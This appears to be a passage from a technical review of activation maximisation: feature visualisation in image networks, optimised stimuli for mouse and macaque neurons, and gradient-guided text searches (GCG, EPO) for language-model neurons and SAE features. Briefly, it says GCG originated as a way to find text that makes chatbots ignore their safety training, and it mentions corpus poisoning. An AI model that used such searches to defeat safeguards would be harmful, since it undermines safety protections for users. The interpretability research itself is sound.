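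The activation at the end of a run is therefore only a lower bound on the true maximum. Eight years later, in *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) worked with GoogLeNet, a much larger network for photographs, and found that the result seemed to keep improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially. The search was still moving very slowly and had not converged.

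Erhan and colleagues let pixel values go outside the dataset's range, because restricting them to it gave worse results on the digits. Some of their optimised images therefore contain pixels darker than black, which no photograph could contain.

### What the regularisers assume

Olah and colleagues report that plain gradient ascent on a large network usually produces images full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns, to which the network still responds strongly. They think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. The patterns arise partly because many vision networks shrink the image from layer to layer by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones, which imprints a checkerboard on the gradient.

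The usual remedy is a regulariser, which is a penalty or restriction that keeps the search near images that look natural. With a penalty, the objective becomes

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,]$$

where $R(x)$ is large for unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. Each regulariser contains an assumption about what natural images are like.

A smoothness regulariser pushes the image towards having similar neighbouring pixels. $R(x)$ can be the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbours, or the researcher can blur the image a little after every step. In most photographs, neighbouring pixels are mostly similar except at edges. Olah and colleagues point out that smoothing discourages edges along with the noise, and that a filter which blurs everything except edges helps only slightly. If a feature detects fine texture, a smoothness regulariser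 penalises the images that the search should find.

With random transformations, the researcher slightly shifts, scales or rotates the image before each step, so that the search maximises the average $\mathbb{E}_T[a(T(x))]$ over transformations $T$. Olah and colleagues shift the image by up to 16 pixels, scale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. The method assumes that a real pattern still activates the feature after a small shift or rotation, whereas noise tuned to exact pixel positions does not. This seems safe for most features, but it might fail for a feature that responds to something tied to a pixel grid, such as the blocks left by image compression.

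Using a learned prior builds in many more assumptions. The researcher trains a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture, then searches for the $z$ that gives the highest activation $a(G(z))$. This restricts the search to pictures the generator can produce. The results are the most photorealistic, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which parts come from the feature and which from the prior.

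Most of these methods appeared between 2013 and 2016. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) lists a penalty on pixel values from 2013 and four methods from 2015: blurring, total variation, random shifts and comparison with patches of real photographs. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new regularisers because earlier optimised images were hard to recognise. Generators followed in 2016. Olah and colleagues place all of these methods on a spectrum from unregularised search to dataset search.

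That spectrum complicates any measurement of coverage because the activation ratio depends on which inputs the search allows, as it does with fluent and arbitrary text. The ratio is 1 by definition if the search covers only the dataset, and highest if there is no regulariser, so a ratio is hard to interpret unless the regulariser is known. *Feature Visualization* gives no ratios. It shows optimised images beside dataset examples and compares them visually.

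### Causes, correlates and diversity

Olah and colleagues' main argument for optimisation is that it separates the causes of an activation from things that merely occur alongside them. Suppose a neuron detects vertical bars, and the photographs that activate it most strongly all show horses behind fences. Someone looking at these photographs might well label the neuron "horses". But the horse's pixels don't affect the activation, so the gradient there is zero, and the optimised image contains bars and no horse.

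The argument weakens as regularisation gets stronger. A generator trained on the same photographs may have learned that horses appear with fences, in which case it adds a horse when it generates a fence. With weak regularisation, the search finds noise that causes the activation but may play no part when the network processes a photograph. Even if the image looks clean, the network may process it along a different internal path than it uses for photographs.

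An optimised image can also contain more than is needed to activate the feature. For one neuron in GoogLeNet, optimising a single image produced two eyes with downward curves above them, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once, favouring differences between them. The new images all showed fur, but some had no eyes and one had upward curves. Dataset examples broadly confirmed that the neuron responded to fur, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

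The reward for difference is a diversity term. For each image $a$, a table $G^a$ records which of the layer's detectors respond at the same places:

$$G^a_{ij} = \sum_{p} r^a_i(p)\, r^a_j(p)$$

where $r^a_i(p)$ is the response of detector $i$ at position $p$. Two images with similar textures have similar tables. The search then maximises the activations together with

$$C = -\sum_a \sum_{b \neq a} \cos(G^a, G^b)$$

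where the cosine is 1 for tables that are identical up to scale, so $C$ rises as the images become less alike.

A plain search returns only one extreme image, but adding the diversity term helps optimisation show more of the kinds of image that activate a neuron. Using this term, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to several types of ball, and a polysemantic one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. However, the term can also add irrelevant details, such as eyes, and it doesn't divide the kinds as a person would, so one image may mix a football with a golf ball. The researcher also chooses how many images to optimise, and a set with fewer images than kinds can't show each kind separately.

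Earlier methods took their variety from the data. Wei and colleagues grouped the training set's activations into clusters and optimised an image for the centre of each. Nguyen, Yosinski and colleagues started the search from varied dataset images. These methods tend to separate kinds of image more naturally, but they start from kinds the dataset already contains. A search from noise with a diversity term has a better chance of finding a kind that the dataset lacks.

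Olah and colleagues checked their interpretations by looking at dataset examples, but only experiments with human subjects can establish how well other people could predict a neuron's responses from the images.

### A noise detector whose optimum is grey

Even a search that finds a neuron's optimal input can mislead about what activates the neuron in practice. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, retell Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that responds to random noise, like the static on an old television. The search may end at a plain grey square, which looks nothing like that static.

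This follows from how random noise behaves in many dimensions. In a greyscale noise image of 100 by 100 pixels, each of the 10,000 pixel values is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0, which represents mid-grey, and standard deviation 1. Zero is the most probable value for each pixel, so the most probable image is a uniform grey square. But 10,000 draws are practically never all close to zero. Their squares add up to about 10,000, so the image's norm, which is its distance from the grey square, is about 100. Noise images therefore lie in a thin shell at that distance from the grey square. Leavitt and Morcos compare the shell to a soap bubble.

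Now let a neuron measure how probable an image is under this distribution. The logarithm of the probability density falls by $\frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$ with distance from grey, so a suitable activation would be

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(20{,}000 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2\right)$$

If the dataset contains noise images and photographs with twice their contrast, the activations are:

| Input | $\|x\|^2$ | Activation |
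|---|---|---|
| Photograph | about 40,000 | 0 |
| Noise image | about 10,000 | about 15,000 |
| Grey square | 0 | 20,000 |

Within the dataset, this feature detects noise perfectly and its top-activating examples lead to the right label, but the optimised image, with an activation ratio of 1.33, leads to the wrong one. More data would not produce examples that activate the feature as strongly as the optimised image, since even a million noise images would all have activations within about 400 of 15,000.

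A smoothness regulariser makes things worse here, because it also pushes the image towards grey. The fixed norm that Erhan and colleagues used rules out the grey square, but the search then returns the random noise it started from, because the gradient points straight towards grey and rescaling undoes each step. This result looks like a success, but every image of the same norm activates the neuron equally, including a faded photograph. The neuron responds to low contrast, and neither the dataset examples nor the fixed-norm search would make this clear.

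The example is artificial, but the general point applies to real features. A maximum is a single point, and the inputs that strongly activate a feature in practice may all lie some distance from it, in a much larger region. Real inputs also rarely combine everything that raises an activation, whereas a search for the maximum tends to. The eyes above may be an example.

Repetition has the same effect. Olah and colleagues made most of their images by maximising a whole channel, which is one detector's responses at every position in the image. If the detector's pattern fills 5% of a photograph, an image that repeats the pattern everywhere can have twenty times the mean response, even if nothing is unusual at any one position. A large activation ratio for such a feature could therefore come entirely from repetition, as with the paragraph of twelve apologies.

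### Optimised images for mouse neurons

Neuroscientists faced the coverage problem long before anyone trained a deep network. They show an animal a set of images, record a neuron, and call the images that excite it most its preferred stimuli. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) traces activation maximisation back to this practice and gives the example of a cell called an "edge detector" because oriented edges excited it most among the images tested. *XDream*, a paper on searching for better stimuli, objects that other images might excite the same neurons more, and that finding them could change the accepted descriptions of those neurons.

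Walker, Sinz and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, searched for the images that most excite neurons in the mouse primary visual cortex (V1), the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. On the first day, they showed each of five awake mice 5,000 different photographs, plus another 100 repeated ten times, and recorded over 2,000 V1 neurons per mouse. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image, then used gradient ascent to optimise images for the highest predicted response. On the following days, they showed these images to the same mice and recorded the same neurons.

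The search resembles the one for artificial networks. It starts from noise, blurs the image after each step and suppresses fine detail in the gradient. Walker and colleagues also trained four copies of the predictive network from different random weights and averaged their gradients, which makes the resulting image less likely to depend on one copy's errors.

Walker and colleagues optimised images for 150 neurons per mouse, or 750 in all. They chose neurons that responded reliably and that the network predicted well, and among those they preferred neurons that the network predicted much better than a linear model did. This selection favours the network's optimised images in a comparison with the linear model's, but its effect on a comparison with photographs is less obvious.

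The researchers cropped 5,000 new photographs to the region of each neuron's optimised image, matched their contrast to that image, and used the network to predict which photograph would excite the neuron most. They then recorded the neuron's responses to that photograph and to the optimised image. They made this comparison in one mouse, as they did the comparison with Gabor patches, the blurred stripes that textbooks give as the ideal stimulus for V1.

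| Comparison image | Neurons | More response to optimised image | Significantly more | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum of the linear model | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| The same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The optimised image beat the best cropped photograph for 76% of the neurons, but the advantage was statistically significant for only about a third. The photograph did significantly better for 11 neurons, whereas chance alone should produce about four such results at the 5% level. So for a few neurons the photograph probably was better, and the search for an optimised image had missed the maximum.

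These counts of neurons don't show how large the gap was, but the predictive network's outputs give some idea. For an average neuron, 1.6% of the cropped photographs reached more than half of the predicted response to the optimised image, and 0.04% (two of 5,000) reached more than three quarters. The activation ratio is below 1.33 for any neuron with at least one photograph above three quarters. Some neurons may have none, so the average doesn't put a limit on the ratio for all of them.

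A larger set of photographs would presumably narrow the gap. The share of photographs that reach three quarters of the optimum is 40 times smaller than the share that reach half. If the share falls by the same factor again over the last quarter, about one photograph in 100,000 would match the optimised image. The true share is probably lower, because the decline gets steeper towards the top, but even this estimate suggests that 5,000 photographs is a small sample for estimating a maximum.

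The photographs showed what kinds of pattern these neurons respond to much better than they showed how strongly the neurons can respond. Walker and colleagues found a striking resemblance between the optimised images and the best cropped photographs, even though they had only 5,000 photographs to choose from. Both showed sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes rather than the stripes described in textbooks. A person who saw only the photographs would have described the neurons in much the same way, but would have underestimated the strength of their responses.

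### Synthetic images for macaque neurons

In experiments on macaque monkeys, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, also used an artificial network to construct the images. They targeted V4, a later stage of visual processing than V1, and predictably drove chosen recording sites there beyond what they call naturally occurring levels. They also tried to control the activity of a whole population of sites independently, with results they describe as unprecedented but not yet perfect. This is harder because an image that excites the entire area, for instance through high contrast, could raise the response at a single chosen site but would fail if the other sites had to keep their responses low.

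The same year, Ponce and colleagues, in *Evolving images for visual neurons using a deep generative network*, optimised images without a model of the neuron. Nobody can calculate a gradient through a living brain, so their search works by trial and error. A generator first produces an image from each of a set of random codes. The experimenters record the neuron while a monkey views the images. A genetic algorithm then keeps the codes whose images drew the strongest responses, and recombines and slightly alters them for the next round.

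This avoids the errors of a predictive model, since every response comes from the neuron itself. But each image takes recording time, and the search can find only images the generator can produce. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* uses the same kind of search and describes a fairly flexible generator, trained to reconstruct images from the activations of a layer in a photograph classifier. Given codes unlike those from training, the generator can produce pictures that resemble no particular object, combining contours, spots, colours and textures in an enormous number of ways. It is therefore a weaker prior than a generator that draws only realistic objects, and less likely to make a neuron that detects curves look like one that detects faces.

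### How recording time limits the natural baseline

In all three experiments, the comparison with natural images depends on how many natural images an animal can view. Walker and colleagues showed each photograph for half a second, followed by a blank screen for 0.4 seconds on average. At that rate, one pass through 5,000 photographs takes 75 minutes, and one pass through the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet, the standard collection in vision research, would take more than 13 days without a break.

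One showing per photograph isn't enough either, because a neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next. The highest of 5,000 single responses would be partly due to chance. Even if every photograph drove the neuron equally well, the highest response would be about 3.7 standard deviations of the noise above the average. Walker and colleagues showed each optimised image 20 times to average out the noise, and doing this for all 5,000 photographs would take 25 hours.

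That is why they used the network's predictions to choose the best photograph. Errors in these predictions bias the comparison in both directions. If the network ranks the photographs wrongly, the neuron may respond more to a photograph that wasn't chosen, which makes the measured gap too large. But the same network guided the search for the optimised image, and gradient ascent tends to find images whose effect the network overestimates. The neuron's true maximum is then higher than the recorded response, which makes the gap too small. The predicted and recorded responses to the optimised images had an average correlation of 0.68, so both errors are possible, and their net effect is hard to guess.

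*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* uses networks that model neurons in V1 and V4 to screen all 1,281,167 images in ImageNet's training set, plus 200,000 computer-rendered scenes, for those with the highest and lowest predicted responses. This is about 250 times as many photographs as Walker and colleagues screened. If one photograph in 100,000 activates a neuron as strongly as the optimised image does, ImageNet's training set would contain about a dozen of them. However, these responses are only predictions, and a larger pool also contains more images whose responses the model overestimates. It is therefore still necessary to record the neuron's responses to the few top-ranked images, which takes only minutes.

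Coverage of kind may be harder for many neurons than it was for those in Walker and colleagues' sample. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that most neurons in visual cortex respond strongly to images with little or no connection in meaning. For example, one neuron might respond to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. Someone looking at those three photographs could easily conclude that the neuron is polysemantic. The paper suggests that neurons may instead respond to smaller features that recur across many objects and that people overlook when they see a whole scene. Optimised images could help decide between these explanations. If repeated searches with a diversity term all produce the same curve or texture, the neuron probably has a single meaning that was hard to see in the photographs.

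Walker and colleagues got similar optimised images from different random starts, and concluded that the selected V1 neurons have few obvious invariances, meaning changes to an image that leave the response the same. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* later used inception loops to search for invariances directly, and found differences between neurons even within one layer of mouse V1. Neurons that receive signals tend to be more invariant than those that send them. A single optimised image therefore leaves out more of what excites the receiving neurons, and researchers need a larger and more varied set of images to describe them.

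## Optimised text for neurons in language models

Gradient ascent can change an image in small steps, but it can't do the same with text because text is discrete. A green pixel can turn red through the shades in between, but *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) points out that nothing lies between the words "green" and "red". For several years, this kept researchers from searching text the way they search images.

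### Why text resists gradient ascent

A language model first looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. All later steps are ordinary arithmetic on these continuous vectors, so a researcher can run gradient ascent on the embeddings as if they were pixels. The difficulty is turning the optimised vectors back into text. The obvious way is to round each vector to the nearest token's embedding, but even the nearest one may be far away.

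Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, compared how strongly optimised vectors and real words activate neurons in BERT. For each of 924 randomly chosen neurons, they optimised a vector for a single word position, then tried every entry in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 in the same position. The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, and the best real words 1.28. Rounding an optimised vector to the nearest real word therefore loses at least 97% of the activation on average. The actual loss is larger, because the nearest word was also the best word for only 0.3% of the neurons. The average cosine similarity between an optimised vector and its nearest word was 0.12. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit".

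No text can produce those vectors, so 42.5 is outside the neurons' activation range in the sense used here, and the gap between 42.5 and 1.28 isn't a failure of coverage. Whole sentences might also activate the same neurons much more strongly than single words do. Baeumel and colleagues take the gap as evidence that single neurons don't represent words, though they allow that the vectors may be adversarial.

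Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried to keep the search close to real tokens. Their input at each position is a weighted average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, with positive weights that add up to one. As a setting called the temperature falls during the search, the weight concentrates on a single token. This technique, the Gumbel-softmax trick, also adds random noise to the weights so that the search tries different tokens.

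Poerner and colleagues tested optimised text on a small model trained on 566,435 image captions. Rounded embeddings activated the neurons less than the best five-word phrases in a corpus of similar text, but Gumbel-softmax phrases activated them significantly more. In the seven examples they print, the Gumbel-softmax phrase activates the neuron 1.16 to 1.43 times as much as the corpus phrase. Optimised text can also show more of what a neuron responds to. The neuron that predicts the word "race" responds to both horse and motorcycle racing, but the top corpus phrase, "finish line at a horse", showed only horses, while the optimised phrase included both.

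The method did much worse on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most, but often ended with a lower activation than they started with. In one case the best word for the position was "hands", but its weight fell early in the search and never recovered. By the end, the only remaining candidates were the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly. They also found a neuron that responded strongly to "for" but much less to the words with the closest embeddings. Activation therefore gives a search that moves smoothly through the embedding space little indication that such a word is nearby.

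### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

A search can avoid rounding by using only real tokens. It starts from a prompt and replaces one token at a time, keeping replacements that raise the activation. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, a twelve-token prompt has about 600,000 possible single-token replacements, and running the network on all of them before each step would be far too slow.

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses the gradient to decide which swaps are worth testing. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training, but the same search works for any feature whose gradient a researcher can calculate. Suppose the prompt $t$ has token $u$ at position $p$, and let $E_u$ be that token's embedding. The predicted activation after replacing $u$ with another token $v$ is

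$$f(t_{\text{new}}) \approx f(t) + g_p \cdot (E_v - E_u)$$

where $g_p$ is the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at position $p$. One pass backwards through the network gives the gradient at every position, and a matrix multiplication then gives all 600,000 predictions. The search has five steps:

1. Start with a prompt, often one made of random tokens.
2. Calculate the gradient and predict the effect of every possible swap.
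3. At each position, shortlist the $k$ tokens with the best predictions.
4. Create a batch of candidates, each of which makes one randomly chosen swap from the shortlist.
5. Run the network on the candidates, keep the one with the highest real activation, and return to step 2.

Step 5 is essential because the predictions are poor. They assume that the activation changes linearly between two embeddings, which is accurate only for tiny changes, and swapping one token for another is a larger change. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) traces the method back to an earlier algorithm, HotFlip, which tested only the swap with the best prediction at each step. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist swaps, then tests a large batch of them to make up for the errors. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), which applies the same estimate to a different task, reports that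 the gradient ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time, but in its top ten 58% of the time.

### One swap on a toy prompt

Suppose a feature responds to phrases that introduce examples, and the current prompt is "fruit for sale", with an activation of 1.0. To keep the arithmetic short, let embeddings have only two numbers. The embedding of "sale" is $(0, 1)$, that of "instance" is $(1.5, 0.5)$, and the gradient at the last position is $(3, -1)$. The predicted change from replacing "sale" with "instance" is then

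$$3 \times (1.5 - 0) + (-1) \times (0.5 - 1) = 5.0$$

The same calculation might give +3.5 for "example", +3.0 for "eg" and +0.4 for "rent". With a shortlist of three, the search drops "rent" and runs the network on the others:

| Prompt | Predicted change | Real activation | Cross-entropy | Activation minus 0.1 × cross-entropy | Activation minus 2 × cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fruit for sale | (start) | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.6 | −7.0 |
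| fruit for instance | +5.0 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 3.5 | −5.2 |
| fruit for example | +3.5 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 | −3.0 |
| fruit for eg | +3.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 6.2 | −9.0 |

"Instance" had the highest predicted activation, but its measured activation is the lowest of the three. GCG keeps "fruit for eg", which has the highest measured activation, and continues the search from that phrase, although hardly anyone would write it.

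The last two columns subtract a penalty for text that isn't fluent. A small penalty still favours "eg", but a large one favours "example".

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues built this penalty into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), an extension of GCG. For a prompt $t$, EPO maximises an objective of the same form as the penalised one for images:

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\, C(t)$$

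where $f(t)$ is the activation and the penalty $C(t)$ is the prompt's cross-entropy. With $\lambda = 1$, a swap that raises the cross-entropy by one unit has to raise the activation by more than one unit to be worth making.

Cross-entropy is only a proxy for human judgments of fluency, but it works well in ordinary cases. *ContextBench* found a correlation of 0.94 between negative cross-entropy and human fluency ratings on a subset of its examples.

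The right value of $\lambda$ is hard to know in advance because it depends on the scale of the feature and on how odd a prompt the researcher will accept. A penalty that barely affects a neuron with activations of 50 would outweigh the activation of one that never exceeds 3. EPO therefore uses several values at once. Thompson and colleagues ran it with a population of eight prompts of twelve random tokens each, and eight values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10, each nearly twice the one before.

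At every iteration, EPO calculates the gradient of the objective for each prompt, shortlists 512 tokens per position and creates 32 candidates per prompt, each with one token replaced. It then scores all 256 candidates under each of the eight penalties and keeps the best candidate for each penalty. The candidate kept for a weak penalty can come from a very fluent prompt, and the same candidate can be kept for several penalties. When Thompson and colleagues required a different candidate for each penalty, the results were substantially worse.

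The output is a set of prompts along a Pareto frontier, where higher activation comes only with lower fluency. GCG is the special case with one prompt and $\lambda = 0$.

Both algorithms often get stuck at a local peak, where no single swap helps. EPO restarts every 30 iterations to help it escape. It picks a random penalty between 0.667 and 6, keeps the best prompt under that penalty and discards the other seven. The frontier gets much worse at first, but Thompson and colleagues report that within ten iterations it is typically better than before at every level of fluency.

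A run of 300 iterations takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. Not counting the gradient calculations, it tests 76,800 candidates, or slightly less than a million tokens of text, far fewer than the 500 million tokens that Thompson and colleagues scanned for their dataset examples.

### What fluency costs

Thompson and colleagues applied EPO once to each of six neurons in Pythia-12B, without selecting them for interesting behaviour. They write L27.N5 for neuron 5 in layer 27, and so on. The published prompts show how the highest activation depends on the fluency limit:

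| Neuron | Best with cross-entropy below 4.6 | Best with cross-entropy below 6 | Best overall | Cross-entropy of best overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2.N0 | 2.59 | 3.93 | 6.71 | 12.0 |
| L7.N1 | 0.22 | 2.54 | 3.41 | 8.0 |
| L12.N2 | 4.95 | 5.11 | 6.78 | 9.6 |
| L17.N3 | 3.03 | 3.18 | 3.62 | 9.0 |
| L22.N4 | 2.60 | 4.84 | 5.41 | 7.4 |
| L27.N5 | 3.02 | 3.30 | 4.59 | 7.4 |

Thompson and colleagues use a cross-entropy of 6 as the limit for ordinary text. Prompts below this limit reach between 59% and 90% of the highest activation found in the same run. The prompt that activates L2.N0 most strongly ends in "shinelicense Copyright Sent" and has a cross-entropy of 12.0, which is higher than the 10.8 that a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens would give.

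Several prompts for L27.N5 differ by a single word or punctuation mark, which shows how much each gain in activation raises the cross-entropy. "wont get it. I think Jace is the best." has an activation of −0.11. Replacing the final full stop with the letter "m" raises the activation to 2.27 and the cross-entropy by only 0.15, which is worthwhile if the cross-entropy penalty $\lambda$ is below about 15. Replacing "best" with "surprise" adds another 0.75 to the activation but 0.76 to the cross-entropy, so it is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is below about 1. Changing "get it" to "get taken" adds 0.28 to the activation and 0.49 to the cross-entropy, which lowers the threshold to about 0.6. Each successive edit makes the text stranger and adds less activation per unit of cross-entropy.

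The trade-off also occurs when text is optimised for targets other than neurons. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) optimises prompts to imitate the effect of a hidden original prompt, and adding a fluency penalty makes them more readable but a worse match for the original's effect.

Thompson and colleagues also tested which tokens in an optimised prompt matter. At each position, they tried 32 replacements from the gradient-based shortlist and recorded how far the activation fell with the best and worst ones. If even the best replacement causes a large drop, the exact token matters. The neuron in layer 2 depended mostly on tokens near the end of its prompt, whereas those in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier words. This test helps distinguish the parts of the prompt that cause the activation from filler.

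### The "example" neuron

The most detailed results concern L10.N5, to which Thompson and colleagues applied EPO 60 times from different random prompts. When its activation is above 5, the text almost always contains a phrase that introduces an example. Some of the prompts that EPO found are:

| Kind of input | End of the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase | to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 |
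| Spanish | reported alterations (* ejemplo | 7.64 | 9.66 |
| Misspelling | email-address Exsample | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| Misspelling | with Source (For exampl, | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| Stacked phrases | the previous price (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| Stacked phrases | link to a topic, for EX'd example | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| Highest activations | in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 |
| Highest activations | Thedate*KKril%). example, | 10.16 | 8.16 |

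The neuron also responds to the misspelling "exmaple", which a dataset search would need a lot of text to find. Stacked phrases such as "ie for example" may not occur in the data at all. Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron detects several phrases separately, so a prompt containing more than one of them produces a higher activation. This would help someone work out how the network computes the neuron's value, and it would be hard to guess from ordinary text.

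However, the two highest activations come from prompts that end in plain "example," and "so for example". The phrase "so for example" gives 7.34 in a fluent sentence and 10.13 after a string of junk, so at least some of the excess must come from the words before it. The fluent stacked prompt in the table has a lower activation (6.71) than the fluent ordinary one. These examples don't isolate the effect of stacking, which would require adding a second phrase to a prompt and leaving everything else the same.

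To compare with real text, Thompson and colleagues collected the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of The Pile. Optimised prompts with a cross-entropy of about 4 activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more strongly than anything in the data. Judging by the table, these prompts reach an activation of at least 7.34. They reach at most 8.6, because that is the highest value any run found below a cross-entropy of 5. The activation ratio for fluent text is therefore between 1.1 and 1.3.

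A larger dataset might close this gap. If the neuron's activations had the exponential tail assumed earlier, raising the expected maximum by this much would take a corpus of 7 billion to 100 billion tokens, which is less text than many language models train on. But if part of the gap depends on combinations that nobody writes, even a corpus of that size would not close it completely.

The range of kinds is less complete than it appears in the table. Many unrelated prompts activate L10.N5 at levels up to 5, and both a search for the maximum and a list of top examples miss them. L3.N1000, another neuron that Thompson and colleagues examined, is polysemantic even at its highest activations. It responds to component-related words such as "modules", to list markers such as "1:", and to the word "depending". EPO found prompts that activate it more strongly than the best dataset example, which reached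 4.6, but these prompts give little idea of what the neuron does.

### How much one run can miss

Across the 60 runs on L10.N5, the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, and the highest for text with a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6. Someone who ran EPO once and got 2.4 would have missed the example-related phrases and might have concluded that the dataset examples covered the whole range. By contrast, Erhan and colleagues got similar activations from most of their random starts on small image networks.

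If one run in ten comes close to the best result, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one that does. Those runs take a little over an hour of processor time per neuron. The six neurons in the earlier table had only one run each, so their maxima may be much higher than the table shows.

A search that changes one token at a time has particular trouble finding two-token words. Suppose a neuron responds to "ejemplo" and the tokenizer splits it into "ejem" and "plo". Adding either half alone makes the text less fluent and may not raise the activation, so the search rejects both and never reaches the whole word.

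### Random directions and the source of the excess

L10.N5 is one neuron with an unusually clear meaning. For a broader comparison, Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions at each of seven layers and searched for text that maximised the projection on each direction. They compared 1,024 prompts of random tokens, a scan of 100 million tokens of The Pile, and EPO. Because some directions are much easier to activate than others, they measured every result in standard deviations above the average for the random prompts.

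For random directions, EPO produced the highest activations when cross-entropy was not limited. When only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6 were counted, the dataset scan did about as well as EPO or slightly better. Nearly all of EPO's excess activation over the dataset therefore came from text that people don't write.

The dataset scan may still have missed the highest activation possible on fluent text, because both methods give only lower bounds. Thompson and colleagues didn't apply the cross-entropy limit to dataset examples, because these are real text by definition, and this favours the dataset in the comparison. If cross-entropy in The Pile follows a normal distribution with the average and spread they report, about 2% of twelve-token passages would have a cross-entropy above 6, and the scan would have covered some two million positions in text as odd as the prompts they excluded.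 They also hadn't tuned EPO's settings systematically, and more runs or better settings might have found fluent prompts that produce higher activations.

A neuron such as L10.N5 may also be easier to activate with fluent text than a random direction is. Training shaped the neuron to respond to particular phrases, which a search can find and combine, whereas a random direction mixes small contributions from many unrelated concepts. The L10.N5 experiment also used 60 runs on one target, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the neuron's advantage on fluent text comes from the neuron itself and how much from the extra searching.

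The researchers could find fluent prompts by accepting a somewhat lower activation. Among prompts within three standard deviations of their direction's maximum, the most fluent had about the same cross-entropies as passages from The Pile. So for a direction with a maximum of 7.5 standard deviations, ordinary-looking text would reach about 4.5.

Thompson and colleagues illustrate EPO's efficiency by saying that a random draw 7.5 standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution would take about a trillion attempts. It would actually take about thirty trillion, because the probability of exceeding that value is about $3.2 \times 10^{-14}$. A trillion attempts corresponds to about 7.0 standard deviations. The correction makes EPO look even better, since the 76,800 candidates in one run would be expected to reach only about 4.3 standard deviations if they were random draws. But 1,024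 random prompts provide very little evidence about a tail so far out, and if real activations exceed 7.5 standard deviations more often than a normal distribution predicts, random sampling would need fewer attempts.

Search methods have developed since these results from January 2024. Thompson and colleagues proposed letting EPO insert and delete tokens, and later versions do so. *ContextBench* adds rewriting by a language model. BEAST builds prompts by appending likely next tokens, and ADAPT, by Cardoso and colleagues, combines that kind of search with gradient-guided swaps. Thompson and colleagues also left SAE features for future work, and these became the main targets of the later methods.

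## Optimised text for sparse autoencoder features

EPO works on SAE features with almost no change, because the encoder only adds one more step for the gradient to pass through. In 2024, researchers tried it on a GPT-2 Small feature that seems to respond to text about legalisation. The first run produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the feature more strongly than any of 24,576 dataset prompts of 128 tokens each.

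They then ran EPO on SAE features in Gemma 1 2B, an older open model from Google, and the results changed their interpretation of some features. They had thought one feature represented something being prohibited, but its optimised prompts were mostly about meetings. The prompts for a "Hmm" feature included other exclamations. Some results were less informative. Several of the strongest prompts for a "quite" feature just repeated the word many times, and one prompt for a feature about repeated tokens contained the fragment "shenan" only once.

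The Gemma results don't show whether EPO exceeded the dataset maxima, because the two were measured on different scales. EPO maximised the plain projection $d_i \cdot x$, which leaves out the SAE's bias and scaling, whereas the published maxima are SAE activations. Suppose a prompt has a projection of 30, the encoder and decoder directions are the same, and the bias is −12. The SAE activation is then 18. If the dataset maximum is 20, dividing the projection by it gives 1.5, but the true activation ratio is 0.9.

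### How much text lies behind the dataset maxima

Two larger studies, *ContextBench* and the ADAPT paper by Cardoso and colleagues, compare optimised prompts with dataset examples from Neuronpedia, a public website that shows SAE features with their labels and top-activating examples. For Gemma 2 2B, which both studies use, the examples come from 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens, or 4.7 million tokens of The Pile. For Llama 3.1 8B, which only *ContextBench* uses, they come from 24,576 prompts from SlimPajama, another public dataset. These prompts total 3.1 million tokens, as many as for the legalisation feature.

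These samples are small compared with the more than four billion tokens Google used to train the Gemma SAEs and the 500 million tokens Thompson and colleagues scanned for the "example" neuron.

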